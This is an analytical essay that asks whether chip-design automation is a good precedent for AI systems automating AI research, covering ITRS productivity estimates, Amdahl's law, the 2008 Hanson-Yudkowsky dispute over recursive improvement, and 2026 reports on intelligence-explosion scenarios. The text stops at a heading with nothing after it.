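# Chip-design automation as a precedent for automated AI research, and where the comparison fails

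## How chips are designed and what software took over

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that carries out or checks steps in designing a computer chip. Engineers have relied on it for more than fifty years, and nobody could lay out a modern chip, with its billions of transistors, without it. In *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots*, Kahng and Koushanfar describe tools that turn a high-level account of what a chip does into the detailed geometry that a factory prints. Kahng, Lee and Li report in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* that the revenue of the companies selling these tools has held at just over 2% of the chip industry's.

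People still decide what a chip is for, how its main parts fit together and when it is ready to manufacture, while software does a very large share of the work in between. This division of labor is why chip design now comes up as a precedent in discussions of AI systems that do AI research.

### One chip from idea to silicon

A chip for a handheld organizer, the pocket device that held people's calendars and addresses before smartphones, was a standard example in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast written jointly by the chip industry's associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and Korea. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (ITRS, 2001) describes a version with 3 million logic gates. A gate is a handful of transistors that computes one elementary function, such as AND. The division of labor described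 below is from the 2000s and 2010s, before language models could write usable code.

Chip design starts with a specification, which states what the chip should achieve. People write it from a product idea and some knowledge of the market, and it lists the chip's functions, speed, power use, price and deadline. Someone has to decide, for example, whether longer battery life is worth a slower organizer, and no tool can look up the answer.

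From the specification, engineers work out the architecture, the high-level plan of the chip's parts and how they work together. They choose a processor and its amount of memory, and decide which functions to build as circuits and which to run as software on the chip. The result is a plan of blocks and connections, often with a rough simulation model. Simulation helps engineers compare plans, but people do most of the work at this stage too. In 2001 the ITRS described the assignment of functions to parts as "a mostly manual task".

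Engineers next turn the architecture into a logic description by writing code for each block in a language that looks much like a programming language. The code specifies which values move between storage elements, called registers, on each tick of the chip's clock, and what happens to them on the way. This description is therefore usually called register-transfer level, or RTL. People write the new code, but they also reuse whole blocks that colleagues or outside suppliers have already designed.

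Software takes over at synthesis. The synthesis program takes in the RTL code, a library of ready-made gates with the size, delay and power use of each, and a list of constraints, such as how soon every signal must arrive. It converts the code into Boolean logic, simplifies it, finds gates in the library that compute it, and swaps in faster or smaller gates until the design meets the constraints. Its output is a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Engineers set the constraints and read the program's reports.

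Placement and routing turn the netlist into a layout. Placement gives each of the 3 million gates a position on the chip, and routing draws the wires between them through several stacked layers of metal. The result is a data file of geometric shapes, and software produces nearly all of it. The scale alone explains why people stopped doing this job by hand. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, calculated that the layout of a leading chip of the time would fill 6,400 pages if printed large enough to make out the shapes.

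Layout is hard for software too. Nobody has a fast method for finding the best layout, so the tools use rules of thumb that find good ones, and the quality of the results is inconsistent. The ITRS cited measurements of 30% variation in layout quality from changes that should not matter, such as renaming items in the input. The tools have kept improving, though. Kahng and colleagues ran three test designs through several releases of one leading tool, and in one manufacturing technology the layouts from the 2010 release needed on average 13% more wire and 9% more power than those from the 2015 release.

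Verification, which means checking the current design against its specification to find bugs, runs alongside all of these steps until engineers are confident enough to stop looking. Software simulates the design on huge numbers of test inputs, and it can prove that a netlist computes the same thing as the RTL code behind it. But people have to decide which behaviors to test and, when an output looks odd, work out whether the design or the test is wrong. The ITRS reported that verification engineers outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor projects in 2001.

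Sign-off is the final set of checks, and the approval, before a design goes to the factory. It produces either a list of violations in the finished layout or a file that the company releases for manufacture. Programs calculate whether every signal arrives on time and every shape obeys the factory's rules, while people set the pass marks and give the approval. Applying the pass marks is not entirely mechanical, because the results depend on the tool's settings. When Kahng and colleagues ran one design through successive releases of a leading timing tool, the safety margins that older and newer releases reported differed by up to 549 picoseconds on one type of check, more than half a clock cycle for a one-gigahertz chip. The difference came from a change in the tool's default constraints.

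The factory then uses the layout file to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon. Machines do the physical work, and the factory sends back the first chips some weeks later. The ITRS put manufacturing time at weeks "with low uncertainty", compared with months or years "with high uncertainty" for design and verification.

Finally, engineers test the first chips. Automatic testers feed in signal patterns, many of them generated by design software, and flag the chips that respond wrongly. People still do most of the work of tracing an unexpected failure to its cause. If the tests reveal no fault, the company can begin volume production. If they reveal a serious enough fault, it corrects the design and pays for a respin, a repeat of manufacturing, usually with new masks. In 2001 the masks and test hardware for one design cost about $1 million, and each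 respin added to that cost.

### How much the software saved

The figures people usually quote come from the ITRS roadmap, which estimated that designing the organizer chip in 2001 cost about $15.1 million and would have cost $342.4 million without the innovations in design technology since 1993.

The second number is a counterfactual estimate from a model simple enough to redo by hand. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest had measured a designer's output in 1990 at 4,000 gates a year, and it put the figure for 2001 at 91,000. Three million gates therefore take 33 designer-years at the 2001 rate and 750 at the 1990 rate. Multiplying each by the cost of a designer-year, roughly $457,000 including salary, overheads and software licenses, gives the two totals. The entire estimated saving, a factor of about 23, is therefore the ratio of the two productivity figures.

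Ten years later, ITRS (2011), in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design*, repeated the calculation for a consumer portable chip with 48.9 million gates. Designing the hardware cost $25.7 million and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations between 1993 and 2009, a factor of about 300. The comparison is often given as $40 million against $7.7 billion, as in Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*. But the first figure, rounded up from $39.8 million, includes $14.1 million for writing the chip's software, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware.

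At 1990 productivity, the 2011 chip would have needed more than 12,000 designer-years. A company would probably have built a simpler chip, or none, rather than pay for that much work. The ITRS also named "less valuable content" as the alternative to prohibitive cost. The $7.7 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the money anyone saved.

It is also not all the work of software. "Design technology" in the roadmap covers methods as well as tools, and the 2011 edition lists what each innovation did for a designer's yearly output:

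| Year | Innovation | Gates per designer-year | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Design teams get automated placement and routing | 5,550 | Tool |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 9,090 | Working practice |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | Reuse |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | Reuse |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | Tool |
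| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 | Tool |
| 2005 | Modeling at a level above RTL | 200,000 | Tool |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | Reuse |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 1,200,000 | Architecture |

The last column is a rough sorting that does not come from the roadmap. By that sorting, reuse multiplied output by about 18, tools by about 5, and the remaining two entries by a little over 3. The categories overlap, since an old block is much easier to reuse when synthesis can refit it to a new manufacturing process. Even so, a large part of the gain came from reusing existing designs.

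There are also reasons to doubt the inputs. Kahng, who co-chaired the group behind the estimates, wrote in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that EDA revenue and research funding had stagnated and the group wanted to put a number on the field's value. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) relayed complaints at an industry conference that the cost chart relied on one company's inputs and a single design, although the note itself called the data accurate. A Japanese working group had put designer productivity in 1999 at six times the Dataquest figure or more, which would make the saving larger. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Kahng and colleagues report that the roadmap's 2013 edition put the cost of that year's chip at $45.4 million and the counterfactual cost at $1 billion, with design technology frozen at its 2000 level instead of its 1990 level. The savings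 are very large in all of these versions, but none of them measures the exact size.

### The gap that SEMATECH feared

Meanwhile, many in the industry thought that design was falling behind manufacturing. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, warned in 1997 that manufacturing capability was growing about 40% a year and design productivity only about 20%. At those rates, the ratio of manufacturing capability to design productivity grows by a factor of 4.7 in a decade, and companies end up able to print far more transistors than they can afford to design into chips. William Spencer of SEMATECH, writing in Spencer and Seitz, compared growth in chip complexity of about 60% a year with the same 20%, which compounds to a factor of nearly 18 over a decade.

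Harry Foster, a verification specialist, argued in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) that the industry had not felt the effects of the gap, based on a 2012 survey of chip projects. Other reports from the same series of surveys suggest why. After the 2010 survey, Siemens' *Part 4* noted that the number of design engineers on a project had hardly risen in three years although designs had grown, and attributed this partly to reuse and automation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported that the 2020 survey also showed bigger designs, along with shorter design times and essentially flat team sizes. Teams had still grown slightly, since Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* takes from that survey a 32% rise since 2007 in the average peak number of design engineers, or about 2% a year.

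The roadmap's table fits Foster's account fairly well. It dates the biggest jump in productivity, from the reuse of small blocks, to 1997, the year of the warning. Productivity growth from 1990 to 2011 averages 31% a year, well above the 20% that SEMATECH feared.

It is still below 40%, and some of the shortfall may have appeared elsewhere. Kahng and colleagues point out that from 2007 each new manufacturing generation allowed twice as many transistors in a given area, while leading products achieved only 1.6 times as many. "Never felt" therefore seems slightly too strong. The industry avoided a crisis, but it seems not to have used all the density that the factories offered. Foster also expected a worse gap in verification, where effort was growing faster than the chips themselves and the remedies that had worked for design would not be enough.

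### What speeding up one part does for the whole

A designer who produces 300 times as many gates a year does not finish a chip 300 times sooner. The standard way to see why is Amdahl's law, a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for computers with many processors. Speeding up part of a process cannot speed up the whole beyond a limit set by the part left unchanged:

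S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that becomes faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. If the original process takes one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p/s. S is the old total time divided by the new total.

Suppose a chip project takes 24 months, including 6 for logic and layout, and new tools make that part of the work ten times faster. Then p is 0.25 and s is 10. The 6 months shrink to 0.6 and the other 18 are unchanged, so the project takes 18.6 months, a speedup of 1.29 times. Another tenfold improvement in the same tools would save only about half a month more. Even if logic and layout took no time, the project would still take 18 months, so the speedup can't exceed 1.33 times.

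The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the job stays the same size, but chipmakers took on bigger jobs. The 2001 edition of the ITRS projected that a designer's yearly output would rise almost a hundredfold by 2016, from 1.2 million transistors to 117.3 million, while the time to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to 9. Most of the extra productivity would go into bigger chips.

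## The argument from chip design to AI research

An argument about AI research starts from this history of chip design:

1. Software sped up some stages of chip design enormously, but the stages left to people and factories set the pace of the whole.
2. AI research has stages of the same kind.
3. Those stages will stay with people, or keep their delays, as they did in chips.
4. So AI research will speed up by a bounded factor.

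The conclusion in the fourth line follows from the first three by Amdahl's law, as long as the division of work stays fixed.

A bounded speedup can still be large. If people keep one twentieth of the work in AI research and software makes the rest almost instant, research goes about 20 times faster. A year's progress then takes less than three weeks, which is too fast to call steady. The conclusion is reassuring only if the slow stages make up a large share of the work.

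The first premise seems broadly right, though the pace was partly a choice, since chipmakers preferred bigger chips to faster projects. In 2011, a company could have designed a chip of the size typical in 1990 with a handful of engineers, but it would still have waited weeks for the factory to make it. So the record is a poor guide to how fast chip design could have become if chipmakers had aimed for speed.

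### Pairing the stages

The second premise depends on what AI researchers do. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list their tasks in *When AI Builds AI*, but note that there is little data behind any such list. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and assemble data. The report also arranges the tasks on a "ladder", roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Chip design is on the bottom rung, engineering, along with coding and debugging.

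The table below pairs these tasks with the stages of chip design as they stood in the 2000s and 2010s. The figure for training runs comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The pairing and the last column are rough judgments that don't come from either group.

| Stage in chip design | Who or what did it | Nearest stage in AI research | Fit |
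|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | People | Choosing a direction and ranking ideas | Fair |
| Architecture | Mostly people | Forming hypotheses and designing experiments | Fair |
| Writing the logic description (RTL) | People, with much reuse | Writing the code for an experiment | Bad: AI systems already write most of it at some companies |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | Software | Running experiments and making code more efficient | Fair: both have measurable targets |
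| Verification | Software and people | Evaluating a trained system | Bad: there is no full specification to check against |
| Sign-off | People, using programs | Approving a large training run or a release | Fair, with less settled pass marks |
| Manufacture | Factories, over weeks | Large training runs, which can take three months or more | Bad: better methods can shorten a run |
| Testing first chips, and respins | Machines and people | Testing a trained system and training it further | Bad: a correction needs no new manufacturing |

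Code is the most obvious mismatch. People kept writing RTL during the decades when software took over layout, but in AI research, coding was among the first tasks that AI systems took over. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. The chip-design precedent therefore did not predict where automation of AI research would start, though it may still show something about where automation stops.

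Training runs have no close counterpart in chip design, though they partly resemble both manufacture and layout. Like manufacture, they are expensive and slow. But manufacture takes weeks however good the chip design is, while a more efficient training method shortens the run, and a company can also improve an existing system with further training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both ways around the delay and say it is unclear how far either can go. A training run is also a bit like layout, since software turns a fairly short description into an object far too large for anyone to write by hand.

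Verification fits badly for a different reason. Nobody has written down everything a general AI system should do, so evaluators choose a sample of tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. That makes evaluation partly a judgment stage, meaning a stage whose goal or standard of success is not fully written down. Specification and architecture are also judgment stages, as are most tasks on the upper rungs of CSET's ladder.

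Two differences between the cases weaken the argument most. First, general AI systems may take over judgment work, which chip-design software never did. This possibility casts doubt on the third premise, that the slow stages will stay with people. Second, research on AI software spends less time waiting for physical processes. This casts doubt on the second premise, because AI research may have no stage with a delay as fixed as a factory's. It also weakens the third premise wherever better methods can shorten a wait.

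One can also accept all the premises and object that the conclusion does not follow. Amdahl's law limits the speedup for a given division of labor between people and machines. If each round of research produces a machine that can do more of the next round, that limit rises. In 2008, people disputed whether this was already happening with chips.

### The 2008 dispute over Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a late-2008 argument on the blog Overcoming Bias between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI system that improves itself would suddenly become far more capable. Tim Tyler, a commenter there, held that Moore's law was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. If he was right, computers had been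 helping to improve themselves for decades, and the result was a regular doubling with no sudden jump.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered with an investment example. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his total grows by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting the interest. If he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four fifths of the interest, his holding compounds at 4% a year.

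The story includes a test of the loop's strength, which is to give the man an unexpected $10,000 and see how his income changes in later years. If he buys one $100 bond a year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his earning power, and the loop is strong.

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He imagined its engineers working with computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run programs on them but learn nothing from how they were built. On a strong version of Tyler's view, the faster machines might cut the doubling time from 18 months to 1.8. Yudkowsky expected "not all that much" to happen, with a doubling time of perhaps 17 months on the new machines and 19 on the old. He guessed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories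 than on computers, so computing power was not holding its engineers back. He added that he didn't work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

His claim is close to the first premise. Faster tools help, but something else sets the pace.

### Engineers who run on computers

Yudkowsky next imagined engineers who are uploads, human minds copied into software, and who run on the chips they design. When the chips get twice as fast, the engineers think twice as fast, and so does everyone else in their economy. Robots with equally fast hands and sensors do the physical work.

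The mathematics starts from Moore's law as people outside the thought experiment see it. Let s be the speed of computers and t the calendar time. With time counted in units of about 26 months, so that a doubling takes 18 months,

s = e^t

Human brains run at a constant speed, so a calendar year always contains a year of thinking, and the historical record cannot show whether chips improve with the passing of calendar time or with the amount of research done. Yudkowsky assumed that research is what counts. Let y be the total time that the engineers have experienced, which he called subjective time. Then s = e^y. But for uploads, s is also the rate at which subjective time passes, since minds on chips twice as fast live through two years in one. Putting the two together gives

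dy/dt = e^y

To solve the equation, move the terms in y to one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the quantity in the brackets shrinks toward zero and y grows without limit. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a particular date, unlike an ordinary exponential curve, which gets very steep but is finite on every date. If y is zero at the start, C is one unit of time, or about 26 months.

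The same result follows without calculus if we assume the engineers' speed changes only when a doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of thinking, but the engineers now think twice as fast, so it takes 9 calendar months. The third takes 4.5.

| Doublings completed | Speed of computers | Months elapsed if engineers use computers | Months elapsed if engineers run on them |
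|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 72 | 33.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 |

The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never passes 36, because each term is half of what remains. After ten doublings, about one day of the 36 months remains, and infinitely many more doublings fit into that day. The equation gives 26 months instead of 36 because in it the engineers speed up continuously instead of only after each doubling.

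Yudkowsky did not expect infinite computation in a finite time, since known physics rules it out, so the curve for research would have to flatten somewhere. He supposed that an Intel staffed by ordinary people would get stuck in 2020 and need ten years to find the next advance. The uploads would also need ten subjective years. If they had started at human speed in 2008, eight doublings would have made them 256 times faster by the time they got stuck, and the ten years would pass in about two calendar weeks.

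Uploads given chips from six doublings ahead, but not the knowledge of how to make them, would progress 64 times faster in calendar time. In the earlier version of the windfall test, ordinary engineers with machines from the future saved perhaps a month on each doubling.

He offered the scenario to show how a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve, and called it "not the tiniest bit realistic". It includes faster minds but not smarter ones, which he thought were the more important and more difficult part of the subject. In reality people would also make extra copies of good researchers, pay to run some of them faster, and try to make the uploads more intelligent. He also did not explain how a whole civilization could come to run on its own chips.

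The assumption about robots matters most for the comparison with AI research. Yudkowsky assumed that hands, sensors and factories would speed up along with the engineers, which removed the physical delays from the scenario. He noted that if hands and sensors were the scarce resource, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'. The scenario therefore shows how much depends on whether factories keep their delays, but it is not evidence that factories would lose them.

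### Whether simulation set the pace at Intel

A commenter called GenericThinker, who said he had designed chips, objected that nobody could design the chips of 2008 on the computers of 1998. He argued that engineers have to simulate a chip before they make it, and that simulating a machine takes more computing power than the machine has. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together and spend more on hardware, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant part of its income.

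Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in the area that develops manufacturing processes, wrote under the post that more computing power brings faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed. Engineers find those paths by simulating the chip's physics, and a more accurate simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Harris also described a colleague who had worked out how to use an electron microscope to watch electric charges move in a working chip. The colleague wrote much of the tool's software in Lisp and used the tool to find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that no one had been able to diagnose. Fast computers make such tools practical because engineers can use less efficient software that is easier to change.

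Yudkowsky asked Harris to estimate the speedup. Harris guessed that Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster if its computers were always ten years ahead. He thought this fitted the history, since design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex and the simulations used up the extra computing power.

Harris and Yudkowsky were estimating different things, so Harris's guess does not contradict Yudkowsky's "seventeen or nineteen months". Harris was talking about design. He assumed no change at all in the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, because much of the physical experimentation "wouldn't go faster". He called this assumption very conservative. Under it, Intel would get cleverer chips with the same number of transistors, and the doubling time in Moore's law, strictly defined, would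 not change even by Yudkowsky's one month. If progress in manufacturing were also proportional to computing power, the whole curve would become steeper, but Harris called this a very big "if".

His account therefore supports one half of the first premise and weakens the other. Physical work still sets the pace for transistors, but within design, waiting for simulations to finish may have slowed progress at least as much as waiting for engineers did. This is one man's recollection and a guess, though it is the most detailed account in the thread.

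Harris and Yudkowsky then discussed whether Intel could simply have bought more machines. Harris said that it generally could not, because software that runs well on many processors at once is hard to write and even harder to change. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how much chipmakers depended on simulating physics. But he pointed out that single processors had by then stopped getting faster, and asked whether Moore's law should be about to slow down if Intel relied on their speed. Harris thought not, because programmers had gradually learned to spread such work over dozens of processors with almost no loss, and often over hundreds, so Intel could keep up most of its pace. He expected trouble mainly with fundamentally new ways of simulating or designing chips.

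Another commenter found this too convenient. If software makes poor use of many processors, Moore's law should slow when single processors stop getting faster. If it uses them well, Intel can buy as much simulation as it likes and improve its chips faster than before. The doubling would continue at its old rate only if the software improved at just the right speed, and there is no obvious reason why it should. This seems the best reply to Harris, though it would be stronger with figures for Intel's spending on computers, which neither side had.

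Tyler objected to the test. He agreed that new computers for Intel alone would change little, but Intel's chips also help the people who write its design tools, make its monitors and put useful knowledge on the internet. Measuring the whole loop would require taking the newer computers away from everybody. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the loop much wider than one company, and everyone in it still thinks at their usual speed.

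### Loops that do not accelerate

A few days after the exchange, Hanson (2008) cited Harris against Yudkowsky in *What Core Argument?*. He accepted that a loop of improvements can in principle produce accelerating growth, but argued that a sudden takeoff requires the loop to be much stronger than everything that works against it.

Hanson had made a more basic objection under the original post, which was that "recursive" can mean two different things. If it means that growth accelerates, someone still has to show that a given case is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, someone still has to show that the loop accelerates, because some loops do not. Hanson also thought the uploads model was too stark because it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest models of economic growth.

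A little algebra supports his point. Let y now be any quantity that contributes to its own growth. If dy/dt = y, every doubling takes the same time, and y grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If dy/dt = y², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y becomes infinite on a fixed date, as it does for the uploads. If dy/dt = √y, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. All three are loops of mutual improvement, because more y makes y grow faster, but only y² gives an explosion.

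Yudkowsky accepted this much. He replied that most self-improving programs would fizzle and that a loop with weak enough returns leaves growth slower than before. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, can translate itself into a faster version once, but repeating the process gains nothing. He wanted to know whether a large change in Intel's computers would produce a large change in its progress. If not, the steady doubling needed some other explanation, such as the way the market rewards better chips. In an exchange that persuaded neither man, Hanson answered that he didn't know where "tremendous" ended and "fractional" began, and that the discussion of Intel had included no differential equations.

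Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later restated the question using the analogy of a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to k new neutrons on average, and the reaction grows only if k is above 1. He defined a similar k for how much further improvement an AI system gets from each improvement to its own abilities. Progress would fizzle out if k were well below 1, resemble the growth of the world economy if k were slightly above 1, and become an explosion if k were far above 1. He described the middle position as roughly Hanson's, though Hanson had not confirmed this.

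The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of short-lived by-products, and without them k would have been below one. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer this example as evidence about AI, but it shows the difference between how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes, which were conflated in the argument over Intel. In his explosive case, an AI system reinvests its gains quickly because it doesn't have to build new chip factories first.

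### The comparison in 2026

Chan and colleagues discuss both quantities in an article published in September 2026, when AI systems already did much of the work. Its 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose research it discusses. They grant Tyler's old point that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, giving the example that better chips run better chip-design tools.

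Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ from chip design in how much of the next generation the present one produces. AI systems are taking over a growing share of research tasks from people, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process than the last one did. Under Amdahl's law, if the share of the work that machines can do rises from a quarter to nine tenths, the maximum speedup rises from 1.33 times to 10 times. Chip-design software also took on more work over the years, but people still handled specification, architecture and final approval. Chan and colleagues predict that in AI research, machines will keep taking over tasks from people, perhaps until they do all of them.

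By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Five months of data from one company is rather little to extrapolate from, but there is no comparable rise in the history of chip-design software.

The rounds also differ in length. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a loop that runs through software alone and doesn't need new chip factories.

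They do not dismiss the argument from chips. Two of the four obstacles they list nearly repeat its third premise: some tasks may prove hard to automate, and some processes, above all training runs, take time. They say that nobody has data showing which tasks will stay difficult, and that there is no direct evidence of how much the delays matter. The other two obstacles are diminishing returns and limits on computing power and data. They conclude, partly from a calculation of how quickly returns to research diminish, that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

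Toner and colleagues found the same division among the people at the CSET workshop. Some observers see researchers' use of AI tools as the early stages of the self-improving machine that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in the 1960s. Others see the tools as mundane, comparable to modern programming languages replacing machine code or spreadsheets replacing paper. Chip-design software clearly fits the second description, because it changed the work of a whole profession while the profession still decided what to build.

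The report describes several ways automation might proceed. In one, which is nearly identical to the argument from chips, AI systems speed up coding and experiments, people still devise the new research programs, and overall progress stays manageable. In another, which the report calls an "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI systems cannot yet make. Research may then go very fast while people remain central to it. The expanding pie arguably better describes what happened in chips, where verification grew until it employed more engineers than design did on some projects.

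Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. Someone who expects rapid progress can call a bottleneck temporary. Someone who expects slow progress can say that the automated tasks were never typical, because they were unusually easy to separate from other work, describe and check. Layout was such a task, and anyone who made this argument about chips in 1990 would have been right for decades. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI systems move from one rung of the ladder to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, ideation and strategy, where progress would show whether AI research is following the course of chip design.

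## Why chip designers kept the judgment stages, and what general AI systems change

Chip-design software took over the stages whose results a program can check, and people kept the stages that require deciding what counts as good. Whether AI researchers will keep the same kind of work depends partly on why chip designers did. Two reasons are plausible, and they lead to different expectations once an AI system can work from a loosely worded request.

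### What makes a stage a judgment stage

A stage is called formal here if a test exists that can pass, fail or score any proposed result without human input, and if the people who want the result accept the test's answer. A judgment stage has no such test. Layout is nearly formal. Programs can measure a layout's wire length and signal delays and count the factory rules it breaks, and engineers mostly accept a layout that does well on all of these. Specification is a judgment stage because no program can calculate which of two product ideas the company should want.

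The definition depends on how people score a result, not on how hard the result is to find. The best layout is hard to find, but two engineers can easily agree on which of two layouts has less wire. A judgment stage can also be easy, as when a manager takes five minutes to choose an organizer with a longer battery life over a faster one.

Acceptance is part of the definition because people sometimes write a test and then overrule it. If an expert moves blocks in a layout that already passes every check, the checks don't capture the expert's whole standard. Most real stages combine written tests with human judgment, including verification, where people choose which behaviors to test.

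### Two explanations

One explanation, the formal-goal explanation, is that people kept specification and architecture because the software could only solve problems that somebody had already made formal. A synthesis program cannot start from a request like "a cheap organizer that lasts all week".

The other explanation, ownership, is about who bears the consequences. When a chip fails, the company loses the price of the masks, some months and perhaps the market. It therefore wants a particular person to choose the goal and answer for the decision to manufacture, however good the tools are.

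For decades the two were hard to tell apart, because the software could not work from an informal goal even if a company had wanted it to. A general AI system can read a loose description, ask questions and draft a specification, so the explanations now lead to different expectations:

| | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Mistakes are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has written an accepted test | Both: software works unattended | Formal-goal: software works unattended. Ownership: software does the work and a person approves it |
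| Nobody has written one | Both: AI systems take over when they are good enough | Formal-goal: AI systems take over when they are good enough. Ownership: AI systems propose and a person decides |

The explanations lead to different predictions only where mistakes are expensive. A study in which a bad design wastes a few hours of computing can show whether AI systems can do a judgment stage, but not whether a company would let them.

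Sign-off provides some older evidence for the ownership explanation, since people still approve the release even though programs do nearly all the calculation. The evidence is fairly weak because sign-off was never fully formal, since engineers have to decide which tool settings to trust.

Both explanations may be partly right. If ownership is the lasting reason, people could end up doing very little of the work while every project still waits for their decision, which might take minutes or months.

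### Work that once seemed to need insight

The division of work between chip designers and software has shifted before. Igor Markov, a longtime researcher in design automation, gives three examples in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Undergraduates now study the algorithms that find good routes for wires, a task people once thought only a human could do. Placement programs now routinely beat human designers. Logic synthesis, which once seemed too abstract for a machine, turned out to need only ordinary loops and conditional statements. Markov concludes that design automation was always a kind of AI and expects this progression to continue.

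The definition above fits these cases better than one based on insight, which would fail because all three tasks seemed to need insight before they were automated. People did the searching in these stages, but they already had a way to score what they found. Engineers could measure the length of a wire and see whether it crossed another long before they had a program that found good routes. They could also check that a smaller circuit computed the same function as a larger one.

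Once software has taken over a stage, one could always call that stage "formal all along", and the definition would then have no predictive value. Stages therefore have to be classified before they are automated, by asking whether an engineer could already write a test whose result colleagues would accept. Engineers could write such a test for routing before routing software existed, but they still cannot write one for the specification of a new product.

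Placement is a harder case than Markov's summary suggests, because experts still rework some of what the programs produce. According to *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026), designers routinely adjust the positions of macros, the large ready-made blocks on a chip such as memories, after a program has found a legal arrangement. They line the blocks up, push them to the edges and keep the empty space in useful places, which conventional tools don't consistently reproduce.

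Ghose and colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote these habits down as directives and gave them to AI agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model they used handles both images and text. On one processor design, the slowest signal in the agents' layout missed its deadline by 81 picoseconds, compared with 88 in a human expert's layout and 144 and 154 in those of two commercial tools. The ranking was similar on a second design. The commercial tools' layouts used roughly 8% to 14% less wire, a quantity that is easy to measure, but had worse timing.

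Two designs are a small sample, but the method matters for the formal-goal explanation. People described the experts' habits in words rather than in a formula, and the agents followed those descriptions. Older software could not have used such instructions, so agents may now be able to take over a stage when experts can describe what they want, even if they can't define it mathematically.

In Tom's Hardware, Markov gives a more mundane example of the same change. Engineers sometimes describe in plain language the metal network that carries power across a chip, and someone then has to convert the description into a form the tools accept. AI systems have cut this job from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although people still need to check the output.

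### Agents with a complete goal

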